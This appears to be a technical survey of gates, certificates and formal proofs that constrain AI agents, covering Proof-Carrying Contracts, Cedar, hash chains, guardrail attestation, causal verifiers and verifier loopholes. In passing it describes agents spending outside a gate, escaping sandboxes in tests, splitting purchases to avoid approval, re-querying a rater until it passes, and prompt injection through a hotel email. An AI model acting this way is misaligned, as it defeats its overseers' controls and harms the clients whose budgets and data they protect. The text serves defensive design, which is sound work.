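2. Suppose an operation starts in a state that satisfies the specification. If it is a control step, the control assumption makes it admissible.
3. If it is an agent's call, the checker has accepted a proof for that exact call, so the delayed obligation is true. The obligation covers every state that the permitted control steps could have led to, including the one where the call now starts. The call is therefore admissible there.
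4. In either case, coverage means that the real operation passes only through states in its model, and all of those satisfy the specification. The next operation starts where this one ended, so the argument repeats.

For world safety, fidelity adds that the state describes the world throughout, and adequacy adds that a world with such a description is safe.

For each call, the gate quickly and mechanically checks that the contract lists the tool, that the input has the right form, that the request is still in time, and that the proof establishes the delayed obligation. People have to justify the seven assumptions beforehand, once for each deployment. The proof that the control step behaves correctly is also part of this preparation, so the gate doesn't need a new proof every time it waits. In Lean, sound checking depends on the kernel, the part of the system that checks finished proofs.

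### What the records mean

To define when a record is true, Ciliberto and colleagues write ρ(w, s) to mean that state s correctly describes world w. Fidelity requires that ρ hold when the contract starts. It also requires that if ρ holds when an operation starts, it holds at every moment until the operation ends.

For the travel budget, ρ says that every payment instruction j satisfies

amount charged under j ≤ limit issued for j ≤ amount recorded for j.

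The first inequality relies on the payment provider's promise to honour its limits, and the second holds because the gate records each limit in advance. The gate also never deletes or lowers an entry, and if it resends an instruction, it reuses the identifier so that the provider does not pay twice.

Adding up the inequalities gives

total charged ≤ total recorded ≤ 2,000.

This proves adequacy for the budget. The proof also covers a hotel that charges the card a week after the contract closes, provided nobody can issue new instructions and the provider still respects the old limits.

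Bookings are more delicate because a record could mean either that the hotel confirmed a room or that it is still holding one. If the hotel cancels, the first statement remains true but the second becomes false, even though the record hasn't changed. The settlement tool needs the second meaning because it is supposed to pay for rooms the traveller can use, so the contract must rely on the hotel to keep its promise. One solution is to give the confirmation an expiry time and have the record treat the room as held only until then. The gate must also ensure that the confirmation has not expired when settlement begins.

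The hotel ratings show the limits of adequacy. The gate can prove that the agreed expert gave a hotel an 8, but not that the traveller will like it. A hotel could write its description to impress a language model. An agent could keep asking about a bad hotel until the expert happened to give it a 7, as a planner can resubmit proposals until a faulty gate accepts one. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest storing and reusing the first verdict, and testing experts on misleading examples before anyone relies on them.

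### Keeping the agent behind the gate

Suppose the agent has somehow got hold of the client's card number. After spending 1,900 euros through the gate, it spends another 300 directly. The client has now paid 2,200, and at least one assumption must have failed:

- If the gate's record still shows 1,900, it no longer describes the world, so fidelity has failed.
- If the record picks up the extra payment and shows 2,200, the specification no longer holds. If the tools' models left out such payments, coverage has failed. If they included them, no call was ever admissible, because the agent might overspend while any call was running. The control step would break its own requirement for the same reason.
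- If the record satisfies the specification and the parties still count it as a true description, then the specification was never enough to protect the budget, and adequacy has failed.

It is therefore better to take the card number away from the agent than to add the agent's possible misbehaviour to the models, which does not help much. This applies a computer security principle from the 1970s called complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to pass through the check that governs it.

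Ciliberto and colleagues propose running the agent in a sandbox, where it has no access to the gate's files, memory or credentials. The contract may let it connect to the company that runs the AI model, but it has no other network access. Engineers can then study each tool as if no agent were present. They prove that if coverage and fidelity hold with no agent present, and the sandbox really does isolate the agent, both properties hold for every agent. The client can therefore replace the AI model without a new analysis, as with Wan and colleagues' gate.

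During tests in 2026, AI agents reached systems they were supposed to be kept out of, so a sandbox needs evidence that it works, like any other part of the trusted base.

If the AI model runs on another company's computers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, including the passport if the view shows it. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't prevent this, and the gate can't block it because no tool call is involved. The parties can hide the passport from the agent, run the model on a machine they control, or accept the company as a recipient.

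An agent also doesn't have to be totally isolated. It may keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything it could do there and none of those actions can break the contract.

### A tree of assumptions

Each assumption breaks down into more specific ones. For the travel budget, fidelity depends on who can change the payment record, whether the provider rejects instructions from anyone else, and whether it respects the limits. Ciliberto and colleagues arrange these dependencies in a tree, with the world-safety theorem at the top and its assumptions below. Engineers call such a structured argument an assurance case. The parties mark how they will deal with each condition at the bottom:

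- They can prove it. An engineer can prove that the payment software records each instruction before sending it, although that proof has assumptions of its own about storage.
- They can assign it to somebody. The hotel undertakes to keep a room until the confirmation expires, and answers for it if it doesn't.
- They can reduce the risk. The gate can compare the dates and price in each confirmation with the request before recording it.
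- They can accept the risk. The parties may know that the contract does not cover everything they care about, and sign anyway.

One condition can have several of these marks. A payment provider might take responsibility for its limits while the client also checks the statements.

This is a practical answer to the audit regress. The chain of justification stops at a proof, a named party or a risk that somebody has knowingly accepted, and an outsider can see which. But a hotel's promise to pay for its mistakes is not evidence that it will hold the room. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same point about payment providers. Compensation helps after a failure, whereas the theorem is supposed to rule the failure out. The tree also leaves out any risk that the people who drew it did not think of, so nobody can assign or accept that risk.

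Building a tree for every contract would take a lot of work, so the paper proposes reusable modules. A payment module would contain the payment software, its environment model, the meaning of its records and the proofs that connect them. Travel contracts and office-supply contracts could both use it with different budgets.

Two modules work together only if running one never affects the other in a way the other's model leaves out. For instance, a hotel might charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a second room, so the payment module has to allow for this even when no payment call is running. If a provider later changes who may issue payments, the tree shows which proofs and contracts need re-certification.

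### Engines that decide from rules

Most existing gates for AI agents apply prewritten rules instead of requiring proofs, so they are fixed verifiers that decide unaided. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one example. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by certain users on certain resources and, as *AutoCedar* (2026) describes, may add conditions about their attributes. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

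Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) kept the *Cedar* language simple so that every decision finishes and software can analyse the rules. An engineer who rewrites a set of rules can use the software to check whether the new set allows exactly the same requests as the old one. If it doesn't, the software returns a request that one set allows and the other denies. In their tests, these checks took 75.1 milliseconds on average to translate and solve.

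Despite its simplicity, Cedar can still fail to enforce a rule. It ignores any rule that produces an error, so a forbid rule that refers to a missing attribute could silently forbid nothing. A separate validator catches most such errors before anyone uses the rules.

These engines are already in commercial use. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks every tool request from an agent against Cedar rules. Customers can write the rules in plain language, which the service translates into Cedar. In a sample rule from AWS, the decision depends on the caller's role and the details of the call.

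Many rules for agents also depend on what has happened before. *FAVA* (2026) examined public software projects with written instructions for coding agents and found that 90% had rules about the order of actions, such as not committing code before running the tests. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which can apply such rules because it uses the history of messages, approvals and tool calls to make decisions. Proof-Carrying Contracts can also apply them by including the relevant history in the state.

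CaMeL, a system from 2025, tackles prompt injection more directly. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, it separates planning from untrusted data and restricts what each tool may do with that data. In the fake hotel email example, CaMeL would try to keep the attacker's text from shaping the plan, whereas Proof-Carrying Contracts would block the tool call after the text had fooled the agent.

Rule engines enforce their rules even on a malicious agent, but somebody still has to show that the rules are enough to protect the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues see addressing this gap as the main advantage of their system. The parties write down what must stay true, and the gate works out what must be proved for each call.

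For the travel contract, though, the advantage is modest. If the booking software supplies the amount already spent, a Cedar rule can permit a payment when spent + price ≤ 2,000. This rule accepts the 900-euro room and makes the same budget decisions as the proof gate, without searching for proofs. Somebody had to work out the rule first, but that was easy. The proof gate is more useful when the exact rule is too complicated to write down or no program can decide it. The paper does not show how often real agreements meet either condition.

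The two approaches can also work together. If an engineer has proved that a rule is safe, an agent can prove that any call the rule permits is safe by evaluating the rule and applying the engineer's general result. The agent could use this shortcut for routine calls and search for a separate proof only when the rule rejects a call.

Ciliberto and colleagues have written their definitions and proofs in Lean 4 and published them with an implementation. They report no experiments, and nobody has yet measured how often an agent finds its proofs in time, how much useful work it completes, how much effort it takes to write a contract, or whether people notice when a contract leaves something out. The theory covers only one acting agent, and a sequel is meant to cover agents that share resources or hire subcontractors.

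## Signed and cryptographic certificates for AI agents

Proof-Carrying Contracts requires a proof about what each tool call can do. Several other proposals from 2026 also call their evidence a proof or a certificate, but a valid certificate can establish quite different things:

- A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a document.
- A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the earlier entries in a log.
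- A hardware attestation shows that a particular piece of code ran in a protected part of a computer.
- A succinct cryptographic proof, which is short and quick to check even when the computation behind it is long, shows that a stated condition is true.
- A proof accepted by the kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean shows that a theorem follows from its axioms.

Only succinct proofs and kernel-checked proofs can show directly that an action satisfies a specification. The other kinds show where a decision or record came from, which a gate may also need to check. Many proposals combine several kinds.

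### Signatures and hash chains

A program signs a document by combining it with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact document, but not that the signer read it, judged it well or was the key's rightful owner.

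*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that issuers of agent certificates could be incompetent or captured by outside interests. It cites Edelman's 2009 finding that websites with TrustARC certification were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. This is an example of adverse selection, where the least trustworthy applicants are the most eager to get a certificate.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also covers the hash before it. For the third entry, this gives

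h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂).

If someone changes entry 2, then h₂ changes, h₃ no longer matches, and the forger has to recompute every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log can do this, so outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the log unless they have a copy of a recent hash or the log has signatures that the forger cannot produce. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the logging systems it compared.

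*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) uses signatures and hashes to detect when an agent acquires a new tool. The agent's signed certificate contains a hash of its list of tools, and a verifier compares this with a hash of the current list before granting access to anything sensitive. If an agent certified to write and test code installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace, the hashes no longer match, and the agent loses that access until somebody authorises the new list.

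The basic check takes 97 microseconds. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier could change the code without changing the hash.

### An action record with five checkpoints

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, starts from a practical problem. An agent that publishes company data might do it with a typed command in one system, a tool call in another and a hosted service in a third, and each system keeps different records. Wang's software converts them into a common format, the action certificate, and takes each action through five checkpoints:

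1. Before the action, the software decides whether to allow it, warn about it, block it, simulate it first or ask for approval.
2. It opens a record for the action.
3. It records what the agent was assuming at the time.
4. If the rules require human approval, it waits for an answer.
5. It records the outcome and closes the certificate.

The finished certificate contains a description of the action, receipts from the system that ran it and from human approvers, the data needed to replay the decision, and integrity evidence such as hashes. It is a proof in the sense that it gives an auditor evidence, but it contains no formal derivation. It is complete only after the action has ended, so any protection beforehand comes from the rules at the first checkpoint and from the human approval.

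A recorded approval may not have protected anyone if the action had already run. Wang therefore labels each action by how far anyone could enforce the approval. Under one label, the action waits for an answer to the approval request. Under another, the software only imports evidence afterwards, so no one can claim it could have stopped the action.

Wang tested the software on 24 scenarios, each replayed on four kinds of system, for a total of 96 cases. The software chose the expected response in every case, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58% of cases and a single risk score in 38%. It took 0.35 milliseconds on average. But Wang has not released the scenarios or the exact thresholds. The benchmark's expected responses also fall into the same categories as the software's output, so a perfect score mostly shows that the software applies its own categories consistently.

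When the software ran without details such as where the data was going and whose account the agent was using, its accuracy fell to 87.5%. Removing the integrity evidence changed no decisions, but the records no longer had a stable fingerprint that an auditor could check.

### Replaying what an agent did

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, define more precisely what makes a record valid. Each run has a contract, which lists what the agent may do and until when, and a hash-linked log of signed events. It also has a replay context, which holds the agent's version, random seeds and captured inputs. A validator accepts the run only if the record is well formed and meets five conditions:

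- A gateway authorised the run under a contract that was in force.
- Every action with an effect has its own signed permission, within the contract's scope.
- Nothing that follows from a refused request has an effect.
- The log's hashes and signatures are intact.
- The replay context matches the hashes in the log.

The gateway makes its decisions before the agent acts, but the validator issues a certificate for the whole run only after the run ends. That certificate can then serve as permission for the next piece of work.

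A replay repeats the run with the recorded inputs in place of live ones. If the agent looked up a share price, for example, the replay uses the recorded web response, because the price will have changed since. A successful replay shows that these inputs lead to this result, but not that the inputs were true.

Recording everything matters because a language model may produce a different output when given the same input again. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the repeatability of their outputs varied 5.8-fold.

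Rhodes and Kang prove that an attacker's chance of getting the validator to accept a run that broke one of their guarantees is at most

(a negligible cryptographic term) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The cryptographic term covers forged signatures and hash collisions. The other terms are probabilities of deployment failures: ε_tc that an effect is missing from the log, ε_dep that the agent used an undeclared input, and ε_clock that the log's clock ran backwards. If these are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.0001, the bound is 0.0031, and stronger signatures would not improve it.

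Rhodes and Kang give no measured values for these terms, but naming them lets an auditor ask for evidence about each one. They suggest keeping ε_tc small by giving only one component the credentials to change anything, and having it log each change before making it. This resembles the isolation that Proof-Carrying Contracts needs. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the signing keys of the gateway or the recorder.

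The prototype runs on a single machine and adds about 2.7 milliseconds per run. This raised the time for one simple action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but increased the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%. A log of eight events compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, but if an agent reads long documents, its captured inputs can add ten to a hundred times as much.

The validator rejected every attack, including attempts to bypass the gateway and alter the log, in tests that ran each type of attack 10,000 times. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this follows from the design, because the attackers could not forge signatures. They also warn that a harmful run can receive a valid certificate if the contract authorises harmful actions.

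### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is software that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. People who use somebody else's agent over the internet cannot see whether the developer runs the guardrail they advertise. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which code runs isolated from the rest of the machine:

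1. The developer loads an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program into the protected area, and the platform computes a hash of them.
2. The developer then adds the private agent, and the wrapper passes its messages through the guardrail.
3. For each response, the platform signs a statement that contains the hash of the code and a hash of the user's request and the response.
4. The user computes the expected hashes from the public code and the conversation, compares them with the statement, and checks the platform's signature.

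In simulated attacks, the check detected a changed line in the guardrail, a changed byte in the statement and a changed response. Running everything in the protected area made responses 34% slower on average, and each signed statement took about another 100 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one.

The signed statement has several limits. The guardrail can make mistakes, and because its code is public, a malicious developer can search for harmful responses that it lets through. A flaw in the wrapper could allow the private agent to bypass the guardrail. In one experiment, the guardrail's model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service, so the statement covered the code that called the model but not the model itself.

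Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. The chain of trust ends at the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services in their tests, which must measure the code correctly and protect the signing key.

### Turning a condition into a polynomial

A succinct proof can cover the condition itself. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Murdoch Gabbay describes how to turn a logical condition into a polynomial that equals zero when the condition is true and is positive when it is false:

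- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)².
- "A and B" becomes the sum of their polynomials, which is zero only if both are.
- "A or B" becomes the product, which is zero if either is.
- "For every entry in a list" becomes a sum over the entries.

Suppose an invoice has two items, a and b, and a total t, and the company may pay only suppliers 7 and 9. The condition "a + b = t, and the supplier p is 7 or 9" becomes

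(a + b − t)² + (p − 7)²(p − 9)².

For items of 120 and 76, a total of 196 and supplier 9, the result is 0, so the payment complies. Changing the supplier to 8 gives 1, and changing the total to 200 instead gives 16.

Some conditions need intermediate steps as evidence. To show that 2² = 4, for example, Gabbay uses a table with entries for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, in which each calculation points to the one it builds on. A table that contains only 2² = 4 fails the check, even though the equation is true.

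For a long list of invoices, working out the whole polynomial would take as long as checking each invoice. Succinct proof systems save time by using the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. In a typical system, the producer commits to its polynomials, and the checker then tests an equation between them at a random point. With 10³⁸ points to choose from, a false equation passes with a probability of at most 10⁻³⁵.

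The proof can also keep data private. A company could show that its invoices add up without revealing the items. But the certificate then proves only that some private values satisfy the condition. Unless something ties them to a real invoice, a dishonest agent could make up items of 120 and 76. One solution is to also require that the private values match a hash signed by the supplier.

Gabbay presents a design but has not yet measured how long it takes to produce a proof. The trusted base would include the compiler that turns rules into polynomials and the settings of the proof system. Zhou also built a version that uses succinct proofs and signatures that can hide parts of a certificate. Checking takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 140 times as long as in the basic version, excluding the time to produce the proofs.

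### Proofs in Lean and Rocq

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to certify the structured steps around a language model, such as matching claims to evidence or calling tools. For tool calls, it uses Hoare logic, which specifies what must be true before an action (the precondition) and after it (the postcondition). For example, the precondition for deleting a file might require that the file is in a permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old.

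The gate checks the precondition, runs the action and checks the postcondition. For a sequence of actions, the certificate must also show that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended. A program can evaluate each of these conditions directly, so the gate works much like a rule engine such as Cedar, with Lean checking the result.

Koomullil compared this gate with a list of forbidden text patterns in a test folder. The original plan was to use malicious text to trick a GPT-5 agent, but the agent refused more than 95% of the time. So Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly, which tested the gate without relying on the agent to misbehave.

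The Lean gate blocked 12 of the 18 (67%), and the list of patterns blocked five. Neither blocked any of six harmless actions, such as permitted deletions. The Lean gate's rate was well below the 95% target Koomullil set in advance, though all these rates are uncertain because there were so few cases.

Every unsafe action that got through satisfied the written rules. Five were deletions within a limit of five files, and the gate blocked a sixth deletion. The other moved a recently changed file, which the gate allowed because Koomullil had deliberately left the age condition out of the rule for moving files. Lean had checked the rules correctly, but they did not cover everything Koomullil had counted as unsafe.

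Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and Koomullil's proof that every certified action is safe depends on none, not even Lean's three standard ones. This is a modest result, because each certificate must already contain a proof of every precondition, so the theorem follows almost directly. Koomullil warns that a proof without axioms doesn't show that conditions such as "the file's owner is the user" are the right ones.

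Re-checking a certificate typically takes less than 100 milliseconds, and listing its axioms takes less than a second. Koomullil has not measured the resources needed to produce certificates. By a rough estimate, the most demanding configurations use 5 to 20 times the resources of an ordinary response, mainly because of the evidence checks, while certificates for tool calls add almost nothing.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) combines formal proofs with a protected log. An AI system returns an answer with a proof, written in a proof assistant such as Rocq, that the answer follows published rules for the given inputs. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the answer, the proof and the time in a log that allows only additions. The commitment fixes the contents without revealing them, so the user can keep the proof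 private until an audit.

The proof shows that the answer followed the rules, and the log shows that the user had this proof before acting. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and online recommendations. They treat the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rules as separate problems.

### Certifying a whole plan

A series of permitted actions can have a forbidden result. Suppose a company requires a director's approval for purchases above 5,000 euros, and an agent splits a purchase of 12,000 into three payments of 4,000. A gate that checks only the size of each payment will allow all three.

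Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, propose certifying the whole plan before any of it runs. One machine generates candidate plans, which include the intended steps, evidence and approvals. A second, the Permissibility Machine, certifies the plans that the rules permit. The plans that can run are

L_exec = L_G ∩ L_cert,

where L_G is the set of plans the first machine can generate and L_cert is the set the second certifies. The proposal is an argument with a formal framework, and Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest judging agents by which of their plans a checker can safely certify, as well as by the accuracy of their answers.

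A gate that checks one action at a time can also catch the split purchase if its records link payments for the same purchase. It would allow the first payment and refuse the second because it would bring the total to 8,000. Checking the whole plan would prevent the first payment too, which matters if a half-finished purchase is worse than none. But the plan's assumptions can become out of date after it is certified, so the gate would still need to recheck them before each step.

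### One fraudulent payment with five valid certificates

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails a company and asks it to use a new bank account. A clerk believes the email and changes the account in the supplier register. An agent then proposes to pay an invoice of 4,800 euros to the new account. The company's rules allow payments of up to 5,000 euros to accounts in the register, a manager approves this one, and the money goes to the fraudster.

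Every kind of certificate could be valid for this payment. The table shows what each would establish and a related problem it would have caught.

| Certificate | What it establishes here | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The manager approved 4,800 euros to this account | Someone changing the amount after the approval |
| Hash chain | Nobody has altered the log of the payment and the account change | The clerk editing the log to hide the change |
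| Attestation | The company's published fraud screen ran and let the payment through | Someone switching the screen off to save time |
| Succinct proof | The amount is within the limit and the account is in the register | The agent paying an account outside the register |
| Kernel-checked proof | Payments under these rules cannot exceed the monthly budget | A flaw in the rules that let payments exceed the budget |

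None of the certificates catches the fraud, because the register no longer gives the supplier's real account. Fidelity has failed, and each certificate either relies on the false entry or doesn't check it. The hash chain would at least help investigators find out when the account changed.

The company could prevent this fraud by checking a signature earlier. If the supplier registers a public key when it signs up, the company can require a matching signature on any change of account, and the fraudster's email would fail the check. The company would then depend on the supplier to keep its secret key safe, and would need another way to confirm changes if the supplier lost the key.

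## Experiments on auditing what a certificate relies on

The fraudulent payment went through because the company trusted its supplier register. The company could audit the register too, but an audit costs money and has assumptions of its own. Three experiments from 2026 each measured the cost of adding one such audit. The audits covered a diagram of causes and effects, the accuracy score of a learned checker, and the tests that decide whether an agent has done its task.

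### Approving actions by their effects

A rule engine can check whether an agent may add an index to a database table, but not whether the index will make the table faster. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a verifier that estimates an action's effect from past records before approving it.

Past records can be misleading. Suppose an index would make a table 2 milliseconds slower. Skilled engineers add indexes more often than others, and they also tune their tables in ways that save 6 milliseconds. If they look after 80% of the tables with an index and 20% of those without one, the indexed tables will appear faster by

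−2 + 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.6 milliseconds.

The verifier relies on a causal graph to avoid this mistake. An arrow in the graph means one thing directly affects another, and the arrows determine what the verifier must hold equal in a comparison. If the records include the engineers' skill, the verifier compares tables with equally skilled engineers and finds the true effect of −2. If they don't, whoever draws the graph can put a double-headed arrow between the index and the speed to mark a hidden common cause. The verifier then requests a randomised experiment, or abstains if no safe one is available.

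Each certificate contains the graph, the variables held constant, the estimated effect, a lower bound on that effect at 95% confidence, a hash of the data and a limit on the risk. The verifier approves an action if the lower bound is at least zero and the cost is acceptable. In Rovai's example, an index saves an estimated 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85.

If the graph is correct and some standard statistical assumptions hold, the verifier has at most a 5% chance of approving a harmful action. It approved no harmful actions in 1,890 simulated cases. But people draw the graph, and the verifier cannot check it.

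### One wrong arrow

In a second paper, Rovai (2026), in *Who Verifies the Graph?*, attacked this verifier by changing only the graph.

In the index example, leaving the double-headed arrow out of the graph removes the information that a hidden cause exists. The verifier then treats the 1.6 milliseconds as the effect of the index and issues a certificate, based on a calculation that is correct for the graph it was given.

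Reversing an arrow can do the same damage. Suppose the index saves 1 millisecond on searches but creates extra work whenever someone changes the table, which costs 3 milliseconds. The total effect is again −2. The correct graph is

index → extra work → speed, and index → speed.

If the first arrow points the wrong way, the graph shows the amount of work influencing whether people add an index. The verifier then compares tables with equal amounts of work, so the comparison omits the 3-millisecond slowdown. It finds that the index saves 1 millisecond and approves it.

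Rovai tested both errors on simulated actions, with 1,050 in each setting. The percentages below are shares of all actions.

| Graph | Harmful actions approved | Beneficial actions approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden cause marked | 0% | 38.0% |
| Hidden cause left out | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| Arrow in the right direction | 0% | 51.1% |
| Arrow reversed | 48.9% | 0% |

The harm from a missing arrow depends on how strong the hidden cause is. When the cause was weak, leaving out the arrow improved the results because the verifier skipped experiments it didn't need. As the cause's strength increased from 2 to 3 on the benchmark's scale, harmful approvals rose from 1.5% to 40.8% of all actions. The certificates contained nothing that distinguished the harmless cases from the dangerous ones.

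### Testing approvals and refusals

Rovai's remedy was to run a separate randomised experiment of 500 observations to test each approval that was based on past records. If the experiment's range of likely effects did not overlap the certificate's range, the gate treated the graph as wrong for that action.

When the graph left out the hidden cause, the verifier approved 177 actions, and the test contradicted the certificate every time it ran. About 30% of the simulated actions had no safe experiment, so the gate refused those approvals without testing them. It ran the remaining 127 experiments and no harmful actions. On a correct graph, the test raised two false alarms in 555 approvals. But 158 of those good approvals had no safe experiment, so refusing all untestable actions would have blocked them too.

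How the gate responds to a failed test also matters. When the hidden cause was weak, the test contradicted 547 of 554 approvals, although none of the actions was harmful. Refusing every contradicted action would have lost 98.7% of the beneficial actions, while deciding again from the experimental data kept nearly all the benefit. When the graph had a reversed arrow, deciding again worked only if the gate ignored the graph. If it analysed the new data with the same wrong graph, it still ran harmful actions in 34.6% of cases.

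The missing arrow had also made useful actions look harmful, so the verifier had rejected 539 of the 555 beneficial ones. Because testing approvals could not recover these, the gate also had to test rejections, of which there were 873. Testing every rejection for which an experiment was available took another 614 experiments, 4.8 times as many as testing the approvals. This brought the total to 741, the same number the verifier had used with the correct graph, and its decisions now matched the ones it had made with that graph.

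Most of the extra experiments were due to the number of rejections. The first 127 experiments, together with the refusals of untestable actions, prevented about 161 harmful approvals, or roughly 0.8 experiments per approval prevented. The other 614 recovered about 389 beneficial actions, or roughly 1.6 experiments per action recovered.

The extra tests were still worthwhile under the benchmark's scoring. Each experiment deducted 0.05 points, while a typical action gained or lost 2 to 3.5 points. Testing the rejections raised the average score from 1.10 to 2.27 after these deductions. In a real company, experiments could be much more expensive, and some actions cannot be tried out safely at all. The company might also never notice that it needed to test its rejections, because rejecting a useful index causes no visible change, while adding a harmful one eventually slows the database.

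Auditing the graph once might take less effort than testing every action. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2022) shows how to calculate the fewest interventions that settle the direction of every arrow. In the example with the extra work, one intervention is enough. An engineer changes the amount of work directly and sees that the speed changes but the presence of an index does not. This settles two arrows, and the third must run from index to speed because the graph cannot contain a loop. But this reasoning assumes no hidden common causes, so it would not replace the test for a missing double-headed arrow.

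Rovai's results come from one verifier and simulated data, and they do not show how often people draw such graphs wrongly. With no harmful action seen in 1,050 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.29%. An overlap between the two ranges does not prove that the graph is right.

### When a better AI makes its checker look worse

Some checkers are learned models that score an output instead of checking a proof. The language model that rates hotels in a travel contract could be one. People often measure such a checker by how often it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A perfect checker gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average.

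*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this number can fall because the AI system has improved. Suppose a booking succeeds only if it is within budget and has the right dates. Suppose also that a budget checker makes no mistakes, giving 1 to every booking within budget and 0 to every other booking.

A successful booking always beats one that is over budget. But it ties with a failed booking that is within budget and merely has the wrong dates. If q is the share of failures that are within budget, the checker's measured accuracy is

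(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2.

At first, the agent might make 100 failed bookings, 80 over budget and 20 wrong only in their dates. The checker's measured accuracy is 0.90. After training, the agent makes ten failed bookings, one over budget and nine wrong only in their dates, and the same checker's measured accuracy is 0.55.

A worse budget checker can also outperform the perfect one if it has learned a little about dates. For example, it might rank a success above an over-budget booking only 95% of the time, but also rank a success above a wrong-date booking 60% of the time.

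| Share of failures within budget | Perfect budget checker | Flawed budget checker |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.635 |

The two are equal when a third of the failures are within budget. Above that share, someone who relies on this number will choose the flawed checker, even though it is worse at catching overspending.

Cieślak and Łubiński found both effects in an engine-design task, where a design had to be feasible to make and meet a mass target. Training raised the share of successful designs from 2.6% to 9.5%, while the measured accuracy of a learned feasibility checker fell from 0.80 to 0.51. A perfect checker's measured accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 0.833 to 0.515. On one set of designs, it scored below an imperfect checker, which got 0.532. On a set of school maths problems, the perfect checker's score also fell but stayed above the learned checker's,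 as the formula predicted.

### Retraining a checker that was working

Engineers may be tempted to retrain a good checker after a low score. Cieślak and Łubiński tried retraining checkers for programs that detect heartbeats in ECG recordings. Each program had to fit a device's memory and speed limits and find the heartbeats accurately. The original checkers perfectly identified programs that broke the device limits.

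The researchers retrained the checkers on an improved AI system's outputs, labelled only by whether each program succeeded overall. On programs from before the improvement, accuracy fell to about 0.9 for small neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for another type of model. When the researchers used the retrained checkers to choose among 16 candidate programs, the chosen program broke the device limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often.

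Labelling the outputs by the device limits alone did not always help. The improved system rarely broke those limits, so the new data contained few of the violations the checker was supposed to catch. In one of the four settings, accuracy still fell from 1.000 to 0.765. Adding older outputs, which included many violations, kept accuracy at 1.000 in all four.

Auditing the checker only on the type of failure it checks for avoids the misleading score, but those failures become harder to find as the AI system improves. When q = 0.2, an auditor needs to label about 25 randomly chosen failed bookings to find 20 that are over budget. This rises to 200 at q = 0.9 and 2,000 at q = 0.99. In a simulation by Cieślak and Łubiński with q = 0.99, about 35% of samples of 100 failures contained none of the relevant type.

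The auditor can avoid this growing workload by mixing in saved failures. The number of failures in the audit then doesn't depend on how good the AI system has become, but the audit relies on the old failures still resembling new ones.

The problem arises only when people judge a checker for one requirement by whether the whole task succeeded. The retraining experiment also used small checkers on a single benchmark, so it does not show how much the same mistake would harm a large language model used as a checker.

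### What a task must leave alone

Benchmarks for AI agents use programs to decide whether an agent has done its task. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that every run uses these programs but usually nobody tests them, so their faults can stay hidden.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) audited the verifier programs for two such benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses business software. Abrich took correct runs, planted an error in each and separately confirmed what the error had changed. This is a form of mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately add faults to check whether their tests detect them.

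The verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work. The other nine were harmless because the software had filled in the right value by default. But the verifiers accepted some runs that did the requested work and also made other changes, such as creating a duplicate record or filling in a field nobody had mentioned.

Suppose an agent must request money from three colleagues. A specification might require that

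requests sent to c ≥ 1, for each of the three colleagues c.

An agent that sends one colleague two requests satisfies this specification. So does an agent that sends the right three requests and then deletes the user's address book. The specification needs to require that each colleague receives exactly one request and that nothing else changes.

The second part is called a frame condition. Appel's definition of a processor instruction had one, which stated that all other registers and all of memory stay the same. Without a frame condition, a proof can show that an action did what someone asked even if the action also caused damage elsewhere. A better proof checker would not help, because this is a failure of adequacy.

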